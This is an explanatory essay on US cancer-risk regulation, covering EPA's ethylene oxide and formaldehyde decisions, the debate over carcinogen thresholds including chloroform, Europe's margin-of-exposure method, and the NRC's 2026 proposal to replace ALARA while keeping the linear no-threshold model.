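Manufacturers use ethylene oxide gas to sterilise medical equipment that heat would damage. In 2016 EPA concluded that the gas was a much more potent carcinogen than the agency had thought. When EPA reviewed commercial sterilising plants, it estimated an MIR of about 6,000 in a million, 60 times its benchmark, but only about 0.9 cancer cases a year nationwide. The rejected limit of one case a year would have allowed these emissions. EPA found the risk unacceptable under the 1989 policy, and in 2024 it issued a rule meant to reduce the MIR to about 100 in a million.

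In July 2025 President Trump gave sterilising plants, including several in Georgia, two more years to meet the new limits (Kann, 2025, *Trump extends time for ethylene oxide facilities to comply with new rules*), so many of the plants had not yet had to comply by December 2026.

A related rule for chemical plants is also in doubt. In April 2024 EPA tightened requirements on six pollutants, including ethylene oxide, at more than 200 petrochemical plants. By September 2026, according to Gardiner, the Trump administration had exempted scores of facilities and was working to rewrite the rule.

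The Clean Air Act allows the president to exempt a source for up to two years at a time if the necessary technology is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. The president does not have to find the risk acceptable, so an exemption can leave neighbours with a risk that EPA has called unacceptable, without EPA changing its estimate or its benchmark.

### Fairness or fewer cancers

Suppose a regulator can afford to clean up only one of the two invented sources. Choosing the city prevents 1.4 cancers a year, while choosing the remote plant prevents one every 1,400 years. A regulator who aims only to prevent as many cancers as possible would choose the city, and a small community near a dirty plant may never get any help. The same aim would lead the regulator to consider sources other than factories. In 1989, EPA officials said industry produced only about 20% of the benzene in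 the air and that most of the rest came from vehicles and evaporating fuel, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The case for protecting the remote community is about fairness. Its residents bear a high risk so that other people can have the plant's products, and having few neighbours does not make that risk smaller. An individual limit prevents an agency from leaving them unprotected because there are so few of them. But an agency that limits only individual risk ignores the 1.4 people a year who get cancer in the city, merely because nobody could have predicted who they would be.

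Doubts about the evidence affect the two measures differently. If both sources release the same chemical, each person near the remote plant receives about 100 times the dose of a city resident. If the chemical has a threshold between those two doses, it would cause no cancers in the city but might still cause some near the plant. Doubts about the linear no-threshold model therefore weaken the case for action more in the city than near the plant, while doubts about whether anyone stays in one place for 70 years mainly weaken the estimate for the plant.

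This is a good reason to use both measures, as EPA does. It is also sensible to start with an individual limit that cost cannot override, then spend money where it prevents the most cancers. But EPA's individual limit is only a presumption, and the number of neighbours can affect whether the agency enforces it. An individual limit is supposed to protect the few people at highest risk. Yet when EPA accepted risks above 1 in 10,000 from storage tanks and coke by-product plants, it pointed out that only about 10 people near the tanks and 100 people near the coke plants had risks that high.

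## When does EPA accept that a carcinogen has a threshold?

EPA accepts that a carcinogen has a threshold when good evidence of how the chemical causes cancer shows that the process cannot start at low doses. Few chemicals have passed this test. The best-known is chloroform, which forms when waterworks disinfect tap water with chlorine. In December 2025 EPA proposed to treat formaldehyde, a gas used in glues and plastics, in much the same way, although its scientists had concluded in 2024 that formaldehyde damages DNA directly.

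### Damaged DNA and damaged tissue

A chemical's mode of action is the sequence of key biological events by which it leads to cancer. Some carcinogens, or the substances the body turns them into, react with DNA. If a cell divides before repairing the damage, it can pass a mutation to its descendants. Toxicologists usually assume carcinogens that react with DNA have no threshold. They call a chemical mutagenic if it causes mutations, and genotoxic if it damages genetic material in any way.

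Other carcinogens do little direct damage to DNA but kill cells. The surviving cells divide to replace the dead ones, and each division carries a small chance of a copying error. If cells that normally divide once a month instead divide every three days, there are about ten times as many chances for an error. Over months or years of repeated injury, the errors can add up to a cancer. A dose too small to kill any cells causes no extra divisions and adds no cancers by this route, so the threshold for cancer is at least as high as the threshold for ordinary poisoning.

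Disputes arise mainly over chemicals that both kill cells and damage DNA. Such a chemical might cause most of its tumours at high doses by killing cells, and a few at every dose by damaging DNA.

### How scientists test a mode of action

EPA's current cancer guidelines, published in full in its *Notice of Availability of the Document Entitled Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), recommend that analysts start by proposing a chain of key events that researchers can observe and measure. For chloroform, the proposed chain is that liver and kidney cells convert it into phosgene, a highly reactive poison that kills cells, and the surviving cells multiply to replace them.

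The analyst then checks whether the dose and timing fit. Each event has to occur before the tumours and at doses no higher than those that cause tumours, and blocking an early event should prevent the later ones. The evidence on chloroform fit well. Mice that lacked the enzyme that makes phosgene did not develop the usual liver and kidney damage. In one experiment, mice developed liver tumours when researchers put chloroform in corn oil directly into their stomachs. In another, female mice that took in a similar daily amount in their drinking water did not. A single large dose can overwhelm liver cells that would cope with the same amount spread over a day. This difference is hard to explain if every molecule has a small chance of causing cancer.

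Rats that drank chloroform developed kidney tumours, but the original study had not clearly shown that their kidneys were injured first. In 2000 a group of pathologists re-examined the slides and found signs of long-term injury and regrowth at the doses that caused tumours. Without that injury, the proposed explanation would have been hard to defend.

Next, the analyst considers whether the chemical could cause tumours in other ways, especially by causing mutations. Most mutation tests of chloroform were negative. Each type of tumour needs its own analysis because a chemical can act differently in different organs.

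The last question is whether the same events could occur in people, and whether children or other groups are more susceptible. Several chemicals cause kidney tumours in male rats by binding to a protein that male rats make in large amounts and people do not, so EPA decided in 1991 to disregard those tumours when estimating human risk. People do convert chloroform into phosgene, so the tumours chloroform causes in animals are relevant to people, but only at doses high enough to injure cells.

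### When the guidelines require a straight line

In practice, EPA's guidelines give a straight line in most situations:

| What the evidence shows | How EPA estimates low-dose risk |
|---|---|
| The chemical reacts with DNA and directly causes mutations | Straight line |
| People's existing exposure is already near the doses that start the process | Straight line |
| The mode of action is not established | Straight line, by default |
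| The mode of action is established and is not linear at low doses, and the chemical is not mutagenic | Nonlinear method, usually a reference dose |
| Several explanations have strong support and none has consensus | Results from more than one method, if useful |

The second row reflects Crump and colleagues' argument that a small dose has a roughly proportional effect when it adds to a process already under way.

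EPA uses linear extrapolation by default because it considers the method protective of health. If nobody studies how a chemical causes cancer, the default stays in place, which gives manufacturers a reason to pay for the research. The disadvantage is that EPA can keep applying the default for years to a chemical that has a threshold, because nobody can rule out every other mode of action.

EPA also uses "nonlinear" in an unusual sense, to mean any curve whose slope is zero at a dose of zero. This includes the squared curve as well as a true threshold. A squared curve still gives some added risk at every dose, though very little near zero. So when EPA sets a reference dose for a carcinogen, it has decided that the risk below that dose is negligible, but not necessarily zero.

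The guidelines do not bind EPA or anyone else. EPA reserved the right to depart from them because of new information or scientific understanding, or a new policy judgement.

### Extra risk in childhood

A second document from 2005 deals with exposure early in life. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2005), it gives specific advice only for carcinogens with a mutagenic mode of action, because most of the available studies of early exposure concerned those. When there are no data on children for a chemical, EPA multiplies the adult risk by 10 for exposure before age two and by 3 for exposure between two and 16. It makes no adjustment after that.

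For someone exposed to a constant level for 70 years, the average multiplier is:

(2 × 10 + 14 × 3 + 54 × 1) ÷ 70 = 1.66

The first two years of life account for about 17% of the lifetime risk, though they are 3% of the lifetime. Calling a chemical mutagenic therefore both rules out a threshold and raises the estimated lifetime risk by about two thirds.

### Chloroform and the goal of zero

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, EPA's practice was to set its nonbinding health goal at zero for chemicals it considered likely to cause cancer in people. In March 1998, after a panel of outside experts reviewed the evidence on chloroform, EPA announced that a nonlinear approach was more appropriate and suggested a goal of 300 parts per billion. In December it adopted a goal of zero anyway, saying that abandoning zero would be a major policy change and that it wanted to consult its Science Advisory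 Board first.

An industry group sued, and in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000) the D.C. Circuit struck down the zero goal. Congress had amended the Act in 1996 to require the best available peer-reviewed science, and EPA had concluded that this science supported a threshold. The court held that EPA could seek more advice and change its mind later, but could not act against its own findings in the meantime.

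Under the ruling, an agency required to use the best science can't keep its default linear model once it has accepted evidence against it. The judges did not decide for themselves whether chloroform has a threshold, and the zero goal might have survived if EPA had found the evidence too weak to displace the default.

In 2001 EPA set a reference dose for chloroform of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram per day and judged that it would also protect against cancer. For an adult who weighs 70 kilograms and drinks two litres of water a day, this corresponds to 350 parts per billion if all the chloroform comes from drinking the water. EPA's 1998 proposal had used the same reference dose but assumed that drinking the water accounted for 80% of exposure, which gave a goal of 300 parts per billion after rounding. The final goal, set in 2006, was 70 parts per billion because EPA assumed only 20%, to allow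 for chloroform from food, air and showers.

The ruling made little difference to waterworks because their binding limit, 80 parts per billion for chloroform and three related chemicals combined, did not change. Two of the related chemicals had goals of zero.

### Formaldehyde on a straight line

Formaldehyde is a harder case. American companies make or import one to five billion pounds of it a year, and the human body also produces it. In 2024 EPA's IRIS programme, which maintains the agency's toxicity values, concluded that breathing formaldehyde causes myeloid leukaemia and cancers of the nose, sinuses and upper throat. It also found strong evidence that mutations contribute to the nose and throat cancers, so it extrapolated the risk in a straight line down to zero dose, which assumes no threshold.

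The resulting unit risk was 1.1 × 10^-5 per microgram per cubic metre with the adjustment for childhood, and 6.4 × 10^-6 without it. The estimate covers only cancer of the upper throat and depends on a study of about 25,000 workers, of whom only about ten died of that cancer. EPA left out leukaemia because it did not have enough confidence in the data.

The short-term benchmark that EPA proposed in 2025 is 0.3 parts per million (ppm), or about 370 micrograms per cubic metre. On the 2024 line, a person who breathed that concentration all day for life would have an excess risk of:

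370 × 1.1 × 10^-5 = 0.004, or about 4 in 1,000

That is about 40 times the level EPA presumes acceptable for hazardous air pollutants. But 0.3 ppm is a benchmark for exposures of about 15 minutes, not a permitted lifetime average. A more realistic case is an adult who breathes 0.3 ppm for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years. Using the same dose-response line without the childhood adjustment, the excess risk is about 3 in 10,000. If the cancer has a threshold above 0.3 ppm, both risks are zero.

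EPA had some doubts about the linear dose-response model even in 2024. Its *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* lists uncertainty about the cancer hazard among the reasons for not counting outdoor air as a significant part of the chemical's unreasonable risk.

### The December 2025 draft

EPA's chemicals office had used the unit risk in that evaluation, which found that formaldehyde posed an unreasonable risk to workers and consumers. In *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025), the office proposed to stop using the unit risk and base its calculation on sensory irritation, the stinging of the eyes and nose that people can feel within minutes. EPA reasoned that irritation begins at lower concentrations than the cell damage that leads to cancer, so preventing irritation would also prevent cancer and make a separate cancer calculation unnecessary.

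Two advisory committees influenced this change: the Human Studies Review Board, which reviews research on human volunteers, and the Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals. As quoted by EPA, the chemicals committee gave several reasons for the change. It said inhaled formaldehyde reacts where it lands, hardly reaches the rest of the body and doesn't build up, and that its effects depend more on the concentration at a given moment than on the total breathed over time. Many members also thought the evidence overwhelmingly favoured a process other than direct damage to genes. The Human Studies Review Board said EPA should consider using irritation as a lower bound for harmful effects.

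EPA also cited the World Health Organization, which took a threshold approach in 2010. Cells in rats' noses multiplied faster at about 2 ppm but not at about 1 ppm, and studies had found no excess of upper-throat cancer among people whose average exposure was 1 ppm or less. EPA's benchmark and the highest concentration without these effects differ by roughly a factor of three.

The rat tumours also support the case for a threshold. In a 1996 study by Monticello and colleagues, no rats developed nasal cancers at 2 ppm or below, but about 1% did at 6 ppm, 22% at 10 ppm and 47% at 15 ppm. A straight line from zero to the result at the highest dose would predict about 6% at 2 ppm. Cell death and regrowth explain this steep rise well. But the 2 ppm group had only 90 rats, so finding no cancers in it rules out only risks above about 3%. Direct DNA damage could still cause a much smaller risk at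 low doses, too small for the experiment to detect.

EPA also changed the irritation benchmark. In 2024 it started from 0.5 ppm and divided by a factor of 3 to account for differences among people, which gave 0.17 ppm. The draft starts lower, at 0.3 ppm, but applies no such factor, so its benchmark is almost twice as high.

EPA chose 0.3 ppm because some hypersensitive volunteers reported more irritation when the concentration alternated between 0.3 and 0.6 ppm. It said that constant concentrations of 0.5 ppm or less caused no effects in any of the four studies it used. But EPA's summary of a 1983 study by Andersen and Mølhave includes discomfort at 0.24 and 0.4 ppm after the first two hours. This is evidence of irritation below the benchmark and suggests that the length of exposure matters.

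The draft would still classify formaldehyde as an unreasonable risk. Five uses, including laboratory chemicals and recycling, would no longer count as inhalation risks to workers, but they would still count as risks through skin contact.

### Objections from California and university scientists

California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) sent EPA detailed objections in January. OEHHA (2026) argued that formaldehyde reacts directly with DNA, so EPA's guidelines call for a linear, no-threshold model. It added that even if this point is disputed, the mode of action is not established, so the linear model applies by default.

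The argument from the default is the more persuasive of the two because it does not require settling the science. A minority of the chemicals committee agreed that mutations contribute to the throat cancers. If EPA thought both explanations had strong support, its guidelines allowed it to present both results, a cancer risk of zero and one of about 4 in 1,000 for the same lifetime exposure. Instead, EPA dropped the cancer calculation. It can reply that the guidelines aren't binding, but the Toxic Substances Control Act still requires it to use the best available science.

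Both sides cite the National Academies' 2023 review of the draft IRIS assessment. OEHHA says the reviewers agreed that direct damage to genes plays a part. EPA's chemicals office points out that the reviewers did not assess the hazard independently and that they criticised how IRIS had used one study of irritation. The review is therefore better evidence that IRIS used accepted methods than that its conclusion about mutations was right.

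Leukaemia is a further difficulty for the draft. It arises in the bone marrow, so a threshold for injury to the nose does not establish a threshold for leukaemia. If formaldehyde hardly gets past the airways, as the committee said, it is hard to see how it could cause leukaemia at all. Either the studies linking the two are misleading or there is a mechanism that nobody has identified, in which case the guidelines call for a straight-line dose-response model with no threshold.

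OEHHA also objected to the benchmark itself. It cited a study that found more nose and throat irritation among adults and children above about 0.065 ppm, less than a quarter of EPA's figure. The volunteers EPA called hypersensitive had been identified by a test with carbon dioxide, not formaldehyde. The World Health Organization, using two of the same studies, had divided by 5 to protect sensitive people, which gave a guideline of about 0.08 ppm over 30 minutes. EPA's number is more than three times as high, although both agencies hold that preventing irritation prevents cancer.

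In comments organised at the University of California, San Francisco, a group of scientists and doctors objected mainly to how EPA had reached its decision. UCSF PRHE's *Comments from Scientists, Academics, and Clinicians* (2026) says that the IRIS assessment reviewed genetic damage in more than 100 pages, while the new proposal has slightly more than one page on inhalation and cancer. The group also accused the chemicals committee of conflicts of interest. It said that some members had direct ties to the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, and that the positions EPA adopted closely matched the industry's.

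EPA set aside a long review without explaining, study by study, where the review had gone wrong. That is a better objection than EPA's agreement with industry, which does not make a scientific claim wrong. EPA (2025) said it needed no further peer review because it was following its reviewers' recommendations. But the committee had reviewed the 2024 draft, before EPA combined a starting point of 0.3 ppm with no allowance for differences among people.

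### Where the proposal stood in late 2026

The change was still a draft in autumn 2026. EPA's *SBAR Panel* shows that on 13 July the agency convened a Small Business Advocacy Review Panel, a group of federal officials who collect advice from small businesses about a planned rule. By late September, EPA had listed no end date for the panel and no proposed rule.

Critics also worry about other chemicals. *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026), published in October by NRDC, the campaign group that brought the vinyl chloride case, predicts that EPA will take the same approach to hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer. Tracey Woodruff, a former EPA scientist who signed the San Francisco comments, told ProPublica that the change "will open the floodgates" because companies want every carcinogen to have a threshold.

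A change to one chemical does not alter the guidelines, and evidence about irritation in the nose is not directly relevant to chromium. But EPA is reconsidering its cancer estimates more generally. According to Harvard EELP's *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values* (2026), its deputy administrator told staff in April to review decisions based on IRIS values, citing complaints that those values exaggerated risks.

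### Do ordinary poisons have thresholds?

When EPA accepts that a carcinogen has a threshold, it treats the chemical like an ordinary poison. But *Science and Decisions*, a 2009 report by a National Research Council committee, argued that many ordinary poisons may not have a population threshold.

Even if each person has a threshold, the number of cases in a population can fall in proportion to dose, because thresholds differ and many people are already close to illness from age, disease or other exposures. Suppose that among a million people, 1,000 have kidneys that would fail if they lost another 1% of their function. A chemical that takes 1% from everyone would make those 1,000 ill. If the losses needed to make them ill are spread evenly between 0 and 1%, a chemical that takes 0.1% would make about 100 ill. The committee pointed to fine particles and lead as pollutants with no apparent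 threshold for effects other than cancer.

It recommended estimating risk in a similar way for cancer and other harms. EPA could redefine a reference dose as the dose that carries a stated risk, such as 1 in 100,000. The public would then learn how much risk remains at a dose that officials call safe.

Kenneth Bogen was partly responding to this proposal when he objected, correctly, that varied thresholds do not guarantee a straight-line dose-response relationship. The committee's argument is strongest when a chemical worsens a process that is already making people ill, as fine particles do for heart disease, and much weaker when a chemical causes an effect that rarely occurs without it. On this view, whether a harm has a threshold depends less on whether it is cancer than on whether the chemical adds to a process already under way.

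### Europe's margin of exposure

European food regulators have a way to handle mutagenic carcinogens without calculating a risk at low doses. In 2005 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommended comparing the dose that causes tumours with the dose that people receive:

margin of exposure = point of departure ÷ human exposure

The usual point of departure is the LED₁₀, a dose with about 10% extra risk. EPA also draws its straight line from this dose. EFSA considers a margin of 10,000 or more to be of low concern. It gets this figure by multiplying the traditional safety factor of 100 by another 100, to allow for differences in how well people repair DNA and for the tumours already caused at the point of departure.

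In 2015 EFSA used a point of departure of 170 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day for acrylamide, which forms when people fry or bake starchy food. An average adult at the low end of its estimates ate 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per day, a margin of 425. For toddlers who ate the most, the margin was only 50. EFSA concluded that acrylamide in food was a concern, but did not predict how many cancers it causes.

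The method avoids presenting an uncertain extrapolation as a measured risk, and it helps officials decide which chemicals to deal with first. But it still involves a choice about acceptable risk. If risk falls in proportion to dose from 10%, a margin of 10,000 corresponds to a risk of 1 in 100,000. Someone who rejects that assumption can reject the conversion, but then cannot know how much protection the margin provides.

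EPA uses the same term in its formaldehyde draft, where it considers a margin of 1 sufficient. That margin is not comparable to EFSA's, because EPA starts from a concentration that it believes irritates nobody, while EFSA starts from a dose that gives many animals cancer.

### What a threshold restores

If a carcinogen has a threshold, some doses above zero add no risk, so the argument that only zero is safe fails for that chemical. A margin of safety also makes sense again, because it can be measured from a harmless level. EPA could therefore set a goal for chloroform in water that was above zero and consistent with the wording of the law, without deciding how many cancers were acceptable.

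Officials still have to estimate where the threshold is and how far below it to set the limit. EPA's two goals for chloroform differed more than fourfold, and agencies' benchmarks for formaldehyde range from about 0.08 to 0.3 ppm even though they all treat irritation as the first sign of harm. The limit also protects only against the effects that the threshold covers. If formaldehyde causes leukaemia by another process, a person could stay below 0.3 ppm and still be at risk.

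A threshold method also gives less information about people whose exposure is above the limit. With a unit risk, EPA can estimate how many cancers a workplace rule would prevent and compare that number with the rule's cost. In its draft for formaldehyde, EPA says that long exposure above 0.3 ppm could lead to cancer, but it has no estimate of how often. Many workers still breathe more than 0.3 ppm, and the law requires EPA to consider the costs and benefits of the rule it is writing to protect them.

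## What happened when the US nuclear regulator was told to reconsider?

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider its reliance on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model and on ALARA, the requirement that licensees such as power plants and hospitals keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when they are already below the legal limit. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to abandon ALARA but keep the LNT model, because it had found neither a threshold nor a better model. It therefore had to say what dose is low enough while accepting that such a dose may still cause cancer.

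Executive Order 14300 aims to raise US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. It directed the NRC to "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits", which are fixed dose limits with no duty to reduce doses further once a licensee meets them.

The NRC already limited doses to 100 millirem (1 millisievert) a year for members of the public and 5,000 millirem (5 rem) for workers. ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") applied below those limits. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that operators must keep trying to reduce doses after meeting the limit. This follows from LNT, under which every dose carries some risk and so every reduction prevents some harm. Licensees may stop only when further reductions are not reasonably achievable.

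### The petitions NRC rejected in 2021

NRC had faced a more radical request in February 2015, when it received three petitions to stop basing its standards on LNT. The petitions relied largely on hormesis, the claim that low doses are beneficial. The petitioners wanted NRC to drop ALARA, double the workers' limit to 10 rem a year and raise the public limit a hundredfold to match. They also wanted to end the lower limits for children and pregnant women.

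The NRC denied the petitions in August 2021. It found "no compelling evidence" on whether hormesis was a valid basis for radiation protection, and noted that none of the authoritative advisory bodies supported using it that way. It also defended ALARA against the complaint that it cost too much, explaining that licensees must take reasonable measures to track and reduce doses but need not reach the lowest possible dose or use every available method.

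In 2026 the NRC said this description was still correct but practice had drifted from it. The case for dropping ALARA therefore rests mainly on how people apply the rule, and does not depend on any discovery since 2021 that low doses are harmless.

### Why NRC kept the straight line

The NRC concluded that no other model yet had both the scientific consensus and the practical detail needed to replace LNT in regulation. It acknowledged that DNA repair and adaptive responses complicate a straight-line extrapolation, and that the margin of error at low doses includes zero risk. But it found too little evidence to refute LNT.

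NRC then considered the fixed limits mentioned in the order. It already sets such limits for injuries with a known threshold, such as skin burns, at some distance below the threshold. Doing the same for cancer would require a known threshold, and NRC said there was no scientific consensus on one. It cited a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies, which concluded that a threshold, if one exists, would be no higher than 1 rem.

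A threshold at that level could tighten the rules rather than loosen them. The workers' limit is 5 rem a year. If NRC accepted a threshold of 1 rem and set the workers' limit below it, as it does for skin, that limit would have to be at least five times stricter. The public limit is 0.1 rem a year, so someone exposed at that limit for 70 years would accumulate 7 rem. This person would stay below the threshold if it applied to a year's dose but exceed it if it applied to a lifetime's.

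The NRC proposes to use "selected aspects of the linear dose response model" while dropping the emphasis on the lack of a threshold. This wording is less clear than the NRC's conclusion, because the NRC calculates the risks of its own limits using a straight line through zero, which has no threshold.

### Graded steps instead of ALARA

In place of ALARA, licensees would have to follow a "graded approach to dose management", in which their duties increase as the expected dose approaches the limit:

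| Who is exposed | Expected dose a year | What the licensee has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Below 25 millirem | Follow the general rules on matters such as waste and emissions, without analysing further reductions |
| Public | 25 to 100 millirem | Compare the cost of further reductions with their benefit |
| Public | Above 100 millirem | Obtain NRC's permission for a higher limit |
| Workers | Above 100 millirem | Train them in radiation safety |
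| Workers | Above 500 millirem | Monitor each worker's dose |
| Workers | Above 5,000 millirem | Use a special procedure for exceeding the annual limit |

The training and monitoring requirements already exist. The 25-millirem step is new, but it would appear in the NRC's guidance, not in the rule, as one acceptable way to comply. A licensee could propose another.

The cost comparison is made in person-rem. One person-rem is one rem to one person or 100 millirem to each of ten people. In its guidance, NRC values avoiding one person-rem at $5,200, in 2014 dollars. A shield that would spare 20 workers 100 millirem each would avoid 2 person-rem, so a licensee could reasonably decline to install it if it cost more than $10,400. At NRC's estimate of 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem, $5,200 per person-rem works out to about $10 million for each death prevented.

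Like EPA's estimates of population incidence, this calculation relies on LNT, because it treats a small dose to many people as equal to a large dose to a few. NRC would therefore use the no-threshold model to decide when licensees may stop reducing doses.

### The risk at the public limit

NRC estimates the risk to someone who receives 100 millirem, or 0.1 rem, every year for 70 years:

0.1 rem × 70 years × 0.0005 fatal cancers per rem = 0.0035

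About 20% of Americans die of cancer, so exposure at the limit for life would raise a person's chance of dying of it from 20% to 20.35%. The same formula gives the risk at lower doses:

| Dose every year for 70 years | Added lifetime risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|
| 100 millirem, the public limit | 3.5 in 1,000 |
| 25 millirem, the proposed step | About 9 in 10,000 |
| 10 millirem, the current constraint on air emissions | 3.5 in 10,000 |
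| About 3 millirem | 1 in 10,000 |

EPA presumes that a maximum individual risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable for hazardous air pollutants. The risk at NRC's public limit is 35 times as high. The true gap is larger, because NRC counts cancer deaths while EPA counts all cancer cases, including nonfatal ones. If half of the cancers were fatal, NRC's figure would correspond to 7 cases in 1,000, or 70 times EPA's benchmark.

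The comparison is between what each agency allows, not what people receive. EPA also treats its benchmark as a presumption and has sometimes allowed higher risks. Both agencies calculate the risk for an unusually exposed person, and NRC points out that licensees' estimates for the public use cautious assumptions about where people spend their time and what they eat. An EPA study of radioactive air emissions from 412 licensed facilities found that most gave nobody more than 1 millirem a year. At that dose, the calculated lifetime risk of death is 3.5 in 100,000.

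NRC calls the risk at its limit "very low", partly by comparing it with the 20% of people who die of cancer anyway. That high background rate makes the extra deaths hard for any study to detect, but it is a poor reason to accept them, because almost any pollutant looks harmless beside the total number of cancers. In its benzene rule, EPA rejected a similar comparison with everyday risks.

### What the 25-millirem step means

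A licensee could skip the analysis if it expected a member of the public to receive less than 25 millirem a year. Nothing in the biology changes at that dose. Under the linear no-threshold model, 24 millirem a year for life adds a risk of fatal cancer of about 8 in 10,000, and the 25th millirem adds as much risk as the 24th.

In this step, NRC is therefore deciding when an analysis is worth the time. It reasons that estimates of public exposure are usually too high and that other rules already control waste and emissions. These are sensible reasons not to study every tiny dose, but they do not show that a dose below 25 millirem is free of risk, and NRC does not claim that they do.

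The step can also conflict with NRC's own cost test. Suppose a plant gives 10,000 people 20 millirem each a year. Their combined dose is 200 person-rem, and NRC would value avoiding it at just over $1 million a year. A $100,000 filter that removed half the dose would easily pass the cost test, but under the guidance the licensee would not be expected to consider it because nobody receives 25 millirem. Real plants rarely expose so many people so evenly. Still, a floor on individual dose does not account for the number of people exposed, and neither does an individual risk limit for chemicals.

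### The case for a stopping point

NRC mainly objects that licensees and inspectors have often applied ALARA "without a reasonable stopping point". The rule requires only reasonable dose reductions, but NRC says that over time people came to expect any available reduction, whatever its cost. A licensee that stops too soon risks a penalty, so it has a reason to keep spending.

Companies also differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and the NRC says their figures are generally far above its own $5,200 per person-rem. If one plant spends ten times as much as another for the same reduction, some of that money could probably do more good elsewhere. Vague wording also makes it easier for inspectors to treat similar licensees differently. In the press release announcing the proposal (NRC, 2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the agency was eliminating "unnecessary ambiguity",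 not lowering the safety standard.

The argument for a clear stopping point is strong even if LNT is exactly right. A society that accepts some risk from benzene to save money can accept some risk from radiation for the same reason. NRC's evidence about the size of the problem is weaker. Its draft analysis estimates that industry would save about $9.5 million a year, which is small for a rule that is supposed to be holding back a major expansion of nuclear power. NRC says it could not quantify all the benefits. Some of the largest might come from new reactor designs. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reports that Nieh expects few major changes at existing large plants but thinks developers of smaller reactors could move faster.

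The NRC could have kept ALARA, published a price per person-rem and told inspectors to enforce it. It considered clarifying the principle but decided this would not produce lasting change. The NRC says its new approach satisfies the Convention on Nuclear Safety, an international treaty that includes ALARA, because it still achieves "optimisation". But the International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary defines optimisation as keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, so the NRC is dropping the term ALARA while maintaining that it will still meet the principle.

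### Whether doses would rise

Critics worry that without ALARA, doses could rise towards the limits. Pappas reports that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. The NRC told McDermott it expected its remaining standards and industry practice to keep doses down. Licensees could also keep their existing programmes.

Some licensees would probably keep up these efforts voluntarily, since they have already paid for shielding and training. But a voluntary practice is easier to cut when money is short. The NRC says that workers rarely receive even a small fraction of the limit because of efforts "generally founded on ALARA practices". It cannot assume that doses would stay as low once those efforts became optional, although nobody can say how far they would rise.

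The danger is greater for workers because their limit is much higher. On NRC's straight line, a single year at 5 rem adds a 2.5 in 1,000 risk of fatal cancer. OSHA treats a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a whole 45-year career as significant. A worker who received 5 rem every year for 45 years would have an added risk of about 11%, nearly three times the 39 in 1,000 that OSHA's limit left for acrylonitrile, one of the highest risks it has accepted for a chemical. (NRC's risk estimate is for the whole population, including children, so the figure for adults would be somewhat lower.)

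NRC says that in 1991 it chose the dose limit for workers so that their risk of dying from radiation would roughly match the risk of death in other industries. This is plausible only if most workers receive far less than the limit. A radiation worker would have to average about 130 millirem a year, a fortieth of the limit, to have the same career risk as the average private-sector worker in 1984, which was 2.9 in 1,000. The limit's acceptability therefore depended largely on ALARA keeping doses well below it. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommended cutting the limit to an average of 2 rem a year, but NRC declined to do so in 1991 and in 2012 rejected a staff proposal to work towards a reduction.

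In its press release, the NRC describes the limits as "well below levels associated with known health effects". That claim is hard to defend for the worker limit. A worker exposed at the limit would accumulate 10 rem in two years, and in the large study of nuclear workers, deaths from solid cancers rose with dose even below 10 rem.

### Limits with more exceptions

The main dose limits would stay the same, but exceeding them would become easier. A worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year if the total for that year and the previous four stayed within 25 rem. The current rules allow up to 10 rem in exceptional circumstances, but no licensee has used that procedure since the NRC created it in 1991. It requires the worker's lifetime dose history, while the new procedure would require only five years of records. The new procedure would exclude minors and women who have declared a pregnancy.

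If risk rises in a straight line with dose, moving a dose from one year to another does not change the total risk much, so averaging over five years is reasonable. But averaging could also let a worker use up allowance left over from earlier years, which would raise the worker's lifetime dose.

Any licensee could also ask for a public limit above 100 millirem. The current rules cap such requests at 500 millirem. NRC would remove that cap, though it says it would probably approve requests that apply outside a site's boundary only for short periods or small populations. A person caring for a patient treated with radioactive material could agree to receive up to 2 rem in hospital and 5 rem after the patient goes home. Carers know about the risk and accept it to help someone close to them, while a plant's neighbours may not have a choice.

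### An ample margin above the limit for chemicals

The proposal also affects the Clean Air Act's requirement for an ample margin of safety. EPA does not have to set its own standards for radioactive air emissions from NRC licensees if it finds that NRC's rules provide this margin. To support that finding, NRC adopted a constraint of 10 millirem a year on the dose from air emissions. It now proposes raising the constraint to 25 millirem and says this would still give EPA an adequate basis for the finding.

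By NRC's calculation, this would raise the lifetime risk of fatal cancer at the constraint from 3.5 to about 9 in 10,000. NRC considers the margin ample because 25 millirem is well below its limit of 100. But under the vinyl chloride ruling, EPA has to decide what level is safe before it adds a margin. Measuring the margin from 100 millirem assumes that a 3.5 in 1,000 risk of fatal cancer is acceptable. EPA could still point out that most facilities emit very little, but the rule would allow them to emit more.

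NRC also argues that adaptive responses in cells would reduce the harm from such small doses. But NRC itself found that no alternative model is ready for use, which weakens this argument. The current model could also underestimate the risk as well as overestimate it, since the study of nuclear workers estimated a higher risk per unit of dose at low doses.

### Still a proposal in December 2026

The executive order gave NRC 18 months to overhaul its rules. In March 2026, NRC officials said they were on course to meet the 23 November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that NRC published the radiation proposal on 15 July and accepted comments until 31 August.

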